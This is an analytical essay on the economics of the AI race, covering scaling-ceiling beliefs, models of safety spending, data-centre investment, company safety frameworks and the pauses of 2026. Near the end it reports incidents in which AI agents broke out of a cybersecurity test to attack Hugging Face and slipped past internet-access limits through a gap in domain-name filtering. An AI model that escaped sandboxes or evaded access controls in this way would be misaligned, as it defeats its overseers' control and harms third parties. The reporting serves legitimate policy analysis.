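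The records are less useful for judging who is ahead, because OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on different code. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a common measure, which would move the companies closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' public-information case. A common measure would make the race safer if luck and new ideas still decide much of it, or if the companies turned out to be far apart. But if they were nearly level and expected scaling to decide the winner, it could lead them to take less care over safety.

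An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by checking each company's figures privately and announcing only whether anyone had exceeded the agreed pace. Rivals could then verify a pause without learning how close they were. They would also learn less about whether larger models still work, so the announcement would give them less reason to start racing again.

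## How much to spend on safety before the ceiling is known

A company can spend money on safety regardless of what its rivals do or how little it knows about the ceiling. If AI levels off while it is still fairly harmless, some of that money will have bought protection nobody needed. If capability keeps rising, safety work that begins only when the danger is obvious may come too late.

The expected benefit of a piece of safety work is

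q × L × Δ × u

Here q is the ceiling belief, L is the loss if dangerous AI goes wrong, and Δ is how much the work reduces the chance of that loss. The last factor, u, is the probability that the work still applies when dangerous systems arrive. It is probably high for training researchers, who can move on to new systems, but it is low for a filter tuned to one model's mistakes.

### Spending now or later

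In an invented example, a disaster would cost 1,000 and can happen only if the ceiling is high. Spending 5 on safety now lowers the chance of the disaster by 3 percentage points. Spending 5 after everyone has learned where the ceiling is lowers it by only 1 point, because less time is left. Spending now is worth

30q − 5

since the 5 is gone even if the ceiling turns out to be low. Someone who waits pays only if the ceiling is high, so waiting is worth

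q × (10 − 5) = 5q

Spending now is better than waiting if q is above 0.2. Between about 0.17 and 0.2, early spending would pay for itself, but waiting is better still.

Waiting saves an average of 5 × (1 − q) in unnecessary work but gives up 2 points of protection, worth 20q. If the ceiling turns out to be low, someone who paid for early safety work loses 5, while an investor who built a data centre may lose most of a very large sum. A fairly low q can therefore justify early safety spending even if the investor should wait at the same q.

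The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Spend now if q is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 |
| The disaster would cost 2,000 | 0.11 |
| Better tools let later work cut the chance by 2 points | 0.33 |
| Better tools as above, but a 50% chance that danger arrives before the answer does | 0.22 |
| A 50% chance that work done now won't fit later models | 0.50 |

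If later work were as effective as early work, waiting would never be worse than spending now. If a company can afford to spend both now and later, and the two reductions add up, it should spend now whenever q is above 0.17 and spend again if the ceiling proves high.

The case for waiting is strongest for research that needs more capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this as an argument used by supporters of racing, then argues against racing. Results from weak systems often fail to show how stronger ones will behave, and stronger systems could do some of the safety research. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align more powerful AI. But somebody has to make that researcher trustworthy first, and that work can't wait for its help.

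The loss of 1,000 in the example is the total across everyone. A company that would bear only a tenth of it would gain at most 3 from work that costs 5, so it wouldn't pay for the work at any value of q, now or later.

### What a whole society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) looks at the problem from society's perspective. If a life is valued at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (around $85,000).

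In Jones's baseline, everyone faces a single existential risk ten years from now, and it is 1% if nobody does anything. No amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If society spends a share s of GDP every year, the remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93s)

If people discount the future by about 1% a year and give no weight to future generations, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

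When Jones changed one assumption at a time, the best budget ranged from 5.9% of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

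Jones's initial risk combines the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone with the chance that it would do so. We can separate them by assuming that the risk is 2% if the ceiling is high and zero if it is low.

| Ceiling belief (q) | Overall risk | Best yearly budget (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 23.2% |

The budget is zero when q is below about 0.12. Above that, it rises quickly and then more slowly, because each further dollar removes less risk. People in this model choose one rate of spending for the whole decade and can't change it when they learn more about the ceiling, so the table leaves out the value of waiting.

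The least certain input is how much risk the spending would remove, since nobody has measured what a year's GDP would achieve. It is also hard to imagine how safety research could absorb 15.8% of the economy when so few people know how to do it. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he accepts that this may not have been the right amount. The case for spending at least 1% looks much stronger than the case for any of the larger figures. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, in a chapter for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without any special concern for the distant future.

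### Risk, impatience and the size of the prize

A high ceiling could also bring faster growth, and people might accept some danger in return. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much danger a planner acting for all of humanity should accept. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI and by between 5% and 40% a year with it.

How much to spend depends mostly on *risk aversion*, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At 1.5, well-being approaches a fixed limit as consumption grows. The table uses growth of 30% a year.

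| Discount rate | Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (patient) | 1 | 88% | 267 years |
| 5% (impatient) | 1 | 34% | 30 years |
| 0.2% (patient) | 1.5 | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 5% (impatient) | 1.5 | 0.28% | 118 years |

A patient planner always wants a later extinction date. With an immediate risk, patience can work the other way. At a risk aversion of 1, the patient planner gambles more boldly, because centuries of rapid growth follow if the gamble succeeds. Growiec and Prettner state this as a general result, but their own figures show the reverse at 1.5. The likely reason is that ordinary growth would also bring people close to the limit eventually, and a patient planner doesn't mind waiting for it. (For a discount rate of 3% their text gives the acceptable risk as 0.0028%, but their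 table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion above 1, which fits most studies of individuals. Faster growth then justifies very little extra risk. At a discount rate of 3%, raising AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% a year lifts the acceptable immediate risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%. With a risk aversion of 1, the same increase in growth lifts it from 9% to 53%. So if a higher ceiling brings both more growth and more danger, a planner with ordinary caution should respond mainly to the danger. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and company heads who will decide are much less cautious than most people.

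### Safety spending in a race

When companies race, no planner sets the safety budget. Gan's model of three competing companies, the source of the "hurdle" for accepting another month of delay, also shows how much of the benefit of safety spending a race can undo.

Each company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The dangerous period, or *takeoff*, begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. It lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common limit on capability research that maximises the companies' joint payoff, as in the earlier comparison.

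The slower path is safer because knowledge from safety research reduces every later danger. At the 5% share, a year of safety research cuts the hazard rate by 64% compared with none. The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows how much of the hazard remains when takeoff ends.

| | Length of takeoff | Hazard left after safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, 5% safety | 18 months | 21% | 75% |
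| Race, 25% safety | 16 months | 11% | 53.6% |
| Common limit, 5% safety | 69 months | 0.3% | 5.8% |

The middle row shows what happens if a rule makes every company put 25% of its computing power into safety. In Gan's model, half of the usual learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. Five times the computing power therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. If the companies left capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 46%.

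But with less danger ahead, a month of delay prevents less harm, so each company has less reason to hold back. The companies raise capability research to 75%, all that the rule leaves them, and the chance of catastrophe ends up at 53.6%. If they also shared a limit on capability research, the same 25% safety share would bring that chance down to 4.1%. Gan raises the same objection to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

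Making safety research more productive causes a similar rebound. If a month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% if the companies kept to their old speed, but they would speed up until it was 66%.

The rebound is probably exaggerated. A split of 75% for capability and 25% for safety leaves nothing for customers, and the companies accept this only because Gan omits customer revenue from their payoffs. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the rebound, because 46% is far above 4.1% even without it.

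The share of the extra danger that comes from the contest for the prize depends on how dangerous takeoff is and on the order of the steps in Gan's calculation. Averaged over both orders, that share is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% if the chance is 25%. In the second case, the harm to others that companies ignore contributes slightly more than the contest does.

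A single company can't reduce the risk much by holding back. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the common limit, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the limit would achieve if it bound all three.

All these numbers apply to a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the companies would not settle on the assumed 50% for capability research at any strength of contest.

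### Early safety research and who pays for it

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers a company without rivals, whose regulator limits how much service its customers may lose. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, the company can hold its safety share at 14.8% instead of 5%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

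The company can lower the chance of catastrophe to 51.0%, with the same loss to customers, by starting with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reducing that share to 5% by the halfway point of capability. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger, and customers lose less when the company takes computing power from them early, because it has less computing power then and its models are weaker.

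The assumption that learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety, rather than the amount, may understate how much computing power early safety work needs. The company's total computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, but under this assumption the company learns as much from using a third of it for safety at the start as at the end. If safety experiments need a fixed amount of computing power, the advantage of starting early shrinks.

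Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research works, including some in which knowledge transfers poorly to stronger models. A regulator who fixed a constant split in advance did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than one who knew which version was true, provided that safety research did not also speed up capability. When it might, the gap could reach 5.9 points. So in this model, a regulator has little reason to delay committing to safety research until it is clear how well the research works, but has more reason to delay if the research might also speed up capability.

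### Adding a ceiling

Neither of Gan's models has a ceiling below its fixed end point, so capability always gets there eventually and safety spending can never turn out to be unnecessary. A simple way to add a ceiling is to stop progress halfway along the capability scale. The table uses Gan's formulas with capability research held at 50%.

| Where progress stops | Chance of catastrophe, 5% safety | Chance of catastrophe, 25% safety |
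|---|---|---|
| At the end point | 75% | 46% |
| Halfway, and the danger ends there | 29% | 18% |
| Halfway, and the danger continues | 62% | 31% |

If the danger ends when AI capability plateaus, the larger safety share prevents less than half as much harm under the low ceiling as under the high one. A low ceiling also makes safety work less useful in the timing example.

The pattern disappears if the danger continues. Gan assumes that danger ends at the top of the scale, for instance because superhuman AI that people still control can help make its successors safe. A ceiling halfway up the scale would rule out that help, and people would keep using systems that might escape control or reach people who would misuse them. The larger safety share then prevents slightly more harm than it does without a ceiling. Expecting a plateau is a reason to spend less on safety only if the systems on the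 plateau are harmless or soon become so. A ceiling below the start of Gan's scale might meet that condition, since AI could not yet automate its own engineering.

### What companies, governments and foundations spend

The newest figure for a company's safety effort is from Anthropic, which Gan reports used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, so if that split still held, safety would get less than 4% of the total. Gan's scenario gives safety a larger share, 5% of all computing power, which is 9% of the amount used for research.

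A single week may not be typical, and the other published accounts don't help much. According to Anthropic's share registration statement, which Gan also uses, serving paying customers took at most 38% of computing costs in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the 2026 period, covered research, model development, internal use and free users, but the statement doesn't show how much went to safety. Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than 64% of a company's computing power, diverting some of that to safety harms customers less than diverting computing power used to serve them. Anthropic may be past that point, but it's impossible to tell because the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

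Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models, based on the company's projections late that year. Epoch AI divides the total into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else, so it doesn't show safety spending separately. If 6% of the training budget had gone to safety, that would have been about $250 million, but this estimate applies a share from 2026 to a budget from 2025 and leaves out salaries.

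According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. One percent of that is $500 million, but the total doesn't show what share is for safety.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it never kept the promise. Because the promise was tied to the 2023 amount, its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI grew. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the 2025 total. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical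 use, an amount that would have grown with the budgets.

Publications offer a rough comparison between companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collects the titles of companies' research papers and posts and has a language model judge which ones concern safety. The resulting share of publications could differ greatly from the share of money spent on safety, since a company may publish its safety work and keep its capability work secret. The paper warns that Google DeepMind's index of papers isn't comparable with the blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic choose to display.

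The easiest public and charitable figures to find are smaller and older. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In early 2025 the foundation then called Open Philanthropy planned to give about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Each figure covers one programme, so neither shows total spending by governments or foundations.

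One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. If 1% is the target, that implies current spending below about $290 million. The rough figure for Anthropic's computing power alone is close to that, so a thousandfold gap is probably too large if company spending counts. A hundredfold gap would imply current spending of $2.9 billion.

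Whether a company's safety spending should count depends on what the company calls safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell. A company that counts all of this work as safety can report a large share of its spending as safety spending without giving up any capability research.

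## What AI companies did as beliefs about scaling changed

Outsiders can't see how much most AI companies spend on safety, but listed companies must report what they spend on buildings and equipment. Those filings, launch dates and published promises allow a rough test of the theory. Public confidence in scaling fell in late 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly a rival could copy a leading method. Confidence fell again in August 2025, then rose through 2026.

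### Three scares and what companies spent

A company that lowers its estimate of how capable AI can become should cancel some investments and postpone others, although the risk of losing the prize to a rival makes waiting harder.

The table shows how much cash four large builders of AI data centres spent on property and equipment, in billions of dollars, according to their quarterly filings. It leaves out leased equipment and includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as the cost of Amazon's warehouses.

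| Quarter | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 23 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 59 |
| October–December 2024 | 28 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 72 |
| January–March 2025 | 25 | 17 | 13 | 17 | 72 |
| April–June 2025 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 88 |
| July–September 2025 | 35 | 24 | 19 | 19 | 97 |
| October–December 2025 | 40 | 28 | 21 | 30 | 119 |

Total quarterly spending rose throughout, except in early 2025, when it was flat. But a quarter's payments mostly reflect orders placed months earlier, so the companies' forecasts for the year ahead are a better guide to what they believed at the time.

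The theory predicted that companies would move to another method if they doubted pretraining but not the goal. Reports of a pretraining slowdown appeared in November 2024, and companies did move, but the reports can't have started the shift because OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September. DeepSeek and Alibaba showed reasoning models of their own in November, Google followed in December and Anthropic in February 2025. This looks like the encouragement in Choi's model, where other firms learn from one firm's success that a stage is possible. The move to reasoning models also explains why spending held up. These models use more computing power per answer, and the same chips can pretrain a model, train it to reason and serve it to customers, so a board could lose faith in pretraining and still think its data centres had kept most of their value.

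Microsoft came closest to the waiting that real-options theory recommends. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled some data-centre leases, and in April the company confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later explained he hadn't wanted to be stuck with years of depreciation on a single generation of chips. That is a reason to wait for better hardware, and it has little to do with a ceiling on AI capabilities. Microsoft's spending in the table stayed at about $17 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025, then rose to $30 billion by the last quarter.

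DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after the o1 preview. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, while DeepSeek published its model and described its method. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion.

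In Keller, Rady and Cripps's slot-machine game, players who can learn from one another's successes leave the expensive experiments to others, so cheap copying should have made the leading companies more reluctant to pay for the next large training run. But cheaper training also buys more capability per dollar, which makes a large run more attractive to anyone who thinks the ceiling is high. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the second view that month, arguing that companies put savings from efficiency into training smarter models.

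The leaders' spending forecasts fit Amodei's account better. In early February Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, compared with $53 billion in 2024, and Amazon forecast about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Meta had announced $60–65 billion three days before Nvidia's shares crashed. It kept that plan after the crash and raised it in April. OpenAI's response to R1 is one of the most direct cases on the public record of a company speeding up because of a rival. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "pull up some releases", and o3-mini came out on 31 January.

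The free-rider problem may still matter in AI. The $5.6 million headline figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so copying cost a good deal more. Cloud companies were also buying chips to serve customers, who would still want computing power if the best model came from elsewhere.

GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 was the clearest example of a loss of public confidence, because the model disappointed people and no new rival appeared at the same time. About a week later, Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI, but that OpenAI would still spend trillions of dollars on data centres. By November he put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In late October Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all raised their spending forecasts for the year, and the four companies' spending rose from $97 billion in the third quarter to $119 billion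 in the fourth.

This test is limited because headlines reflect what the public believes, rather than what company leaders believe. OpenAI had announced in July 2025 that an unreleased model had scored at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so its managers had a reason to discount the reaction to GPT-5. The capability index showed that they would have been right to do so. Perhaps q fell among journalists but hardly changed among the company leaders who decide on spending.

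The data also show very little variation, because spending kept rising. The four companies spent about $228 billion in 2024 and $376 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, a figure that includes some leases the table omits. The faster growth in 2026 fits the rise in confidence after November 2025. But spending also rose when confidence fell, so the data are consistent with almost any theory in which companies want to spend more.

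### Spending too much or too little

On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". His reason was that Google could use the infrastructure for other things if AI disappointed. This is a standard real-options argument, because hardware with other uses makes it safer to invest at once, as in the earlier waiting example.

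Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more worried about overspending. At a conference that December, he said companies have to order computing power a year or two before they know how much revenue it will bring. A company that orders too little turns customers away, and one that orders too much may go bankrupt. He thought some competitors were taking unwise risks.

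The difference may have less to do with beliefs about the ceiling than with each company's ability to survive being wrong about it. Alphabet and Meta have large advertising businesses to fall back on, and Anthropic had nothing similar. So two chief executives with the same q could sensibly order very different numbers of chips. All three men were also explaining their companies' plans to investors, so their statements may not accurately reflect their beliefs.

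Contracts are harder to dismiss as evidence of what companies believed. In October 2025 Meta arranged for funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to own 80% of its $27 billion Hyperion data-centre project in Louisiana. Meta leases the site for an initial four years, with the right to extend. An executive certain of a high ceiling would have little use for the right to leave after four years, so Meta was paying for the option to leave even while Zuckerberg argued for boldness. The investors wanted protection too, which made that option less valuable. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may owe them a capped payment to cover a fall in the site's value.

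### Promises to stop, and exceptions for rivals

Safety frameworks are policies that set out what AI companies will do when their models become dangerous. They are the closest companies come to stating their strategies in the games from earlier sections, including how they would respond if a rival did not hold back.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. This version allowed Anthropic to substantially loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

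Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Its revised policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. The reasoning is the same as in Tan's model, where the expected loss from catastrophe does not affect a player's decision because a player who holds back faces it anyway.

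Other companies made similar exceptions in 2025. Google DeepMind said in its February framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its own framework that month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. OpenAI said in its April framework that it would halt development if a model reached its "Critical" level before the company had specified adequate safeguards. But it also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

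The third condition matters most because, if every company uses its own estimate of the added risk, each can conclude that its contribution is small, and all can lower their safeguards together. Requiring each company to remain more protective than its rival slows this down, but the others still measure their safeguards against those of the least careful company.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. PC Gamer quotes the old wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new version's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.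 Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now promise a delay only if its leaders both thought the company was ahead in the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

This change came as confidence in scaling was growing. A month earlier, Amodei had written that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself, in an essay that *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates to 26 January. If belief in a high ceiling were enough to make companies more cautious, the company should have kept its promise to pause. Dropping the promise fits a race in which the prize grows faster than the harm everyone would share, or one in which nobody expects rivals to hold back.

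Anthropic's stated reasons point to the second. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) also said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the old one's benefits and shortcomings. If the old rule had proved hard to apply, the company might have dropped it whatever it believed about the ceiling.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

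At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei had both been open to slowing down if their rivals did too. Amodei worried that nobody could enforce such a deal with China. He said that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Both men had the attitudes of players in a coordination game who don't trust the third player, and neither company paused.

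The first real pause followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could restart. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development.

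On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The statement describes great cost and delays to research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also came out some weeks late because "everything was paused" after the Hugging Face attack.

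Anthropic, which had once promised to pause, did not follow OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI stopped part of its work while a rival raced ahead, even though its written policy allowed weaker safeguards in that situation. On this evidence, the clauses are poor predictors of what companies will do. However, OpenAI's framework did require it to slow Astra, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting that framework.

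Talk of slowing down spread in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said that laboratories might need to slow development as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei (2026) then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: companies would accept outside evaluators with employee-level access, democratic governments and companies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and the United States would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators inside a company shorten the time before rivals could learn of a secret lead, and Anthropic could let them in without slowing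 down.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was meant to be retrieving information during training got around the limits on its internet access. It exploited a gap in the filtering of domain-name requests to reach a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and it reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the company's paid services for developers kept running, so the pause delayed research but lost OpenAI little immediate revenue. Similarly, a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps earning from what it has already built.

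On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is much of what makes an agent valuable, so this is a small example of a model's value and danger increasing together. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

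Anthropic's delay came last. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using that model to improve the next. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

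Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But when forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay, they estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They think this estimate is slightly low.

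The two figures measure different things. The delay stops one large pretraining run, while Anthropic's researchers and existing models keep developing methods that will improve the postponed run. Anthropic could therefore lose six weeks of its lead on a new product while barely delaying dangerous AI. In terms of the earlier models, the company would accept a real competitive disadvantage for a small reduction in shared danger.

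Limits on using new models for research would delay AI progress more, because they slow the feedback from one generation of AI to the next. Lifland's group estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60–90 day wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and the group assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

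Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. It disagrees with Amodei partly about how fast safety can catch up. In September Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland's group expects to need many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In the pacing model, these are different estimates of g, the speed of safety progress. If g is low, a slowdown that rivals don't join is much less useful.

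### Other explanations for the restraint

A pause that a company calls a safety measure might have other causes. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that when OpenAI announced its August pause, some people online suspected that laboratories would start using safety to explain disappointing training runs. OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Its second-quarter revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter.

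Those numbers can be read in opposite ways, because a company that has fallen behind may want an excuse for a poor result but also has the most to lose by stopping. The later pause is harder to explain as an excuse, because OpenAI described an embarrassing failure in some detail and gave up a training run. But Altman said in August that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so the immediate sacrifice was limited.

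OpenAI was also short of computing capacity when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra. A company short of capacity gives up less by pausing training, since it can use at least some of the chips to serve paying customers.

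Similar doubts surround Anthropic's delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and was moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it normally would. The timing fits, because Kaplan's loss curve includes an unreleased model from November. That doesn't rule out a safety motive, since a company can delay its next run for safety reasons and still use the chips for other work. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capability work to safety, which a normal training cycle would not explain.

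RogerDearnaley also gave a reason why Anthropic would slow down a little but not stop. If its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping alone would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. This is a numerical example of Tan's saviour premium, and a rival with equal confidence in itself could use the same reasoning.

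Both companies also had to consider investors. In August they were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's delay became public less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A reputation for care might reassure shareholders who fear lawsuits, but a slower schedule could worry those who bought shares for growth.

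Employees may have mattered more. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had left by August, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Amodei describes similar pressure in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a careless company loses staff long before any catastrophe. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, that makes caution more rewarding while everyone waits for AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence in order to lead this "race to the top", and so encourages others to race towards both.

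### High ceiling or visible danger

The main problem with using 2026 as a test is that beliefs about how capable AI could become changed at the same time as beliefs about how dangerous it is. Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August statement likewise cited the attack, Astra's possible hacking abilities and rapid progress in its own research. Faster progress is a reason to expect a higher capability ceiling, while the attack is evidence about how much harm a capable system might do and how hard it is to control.

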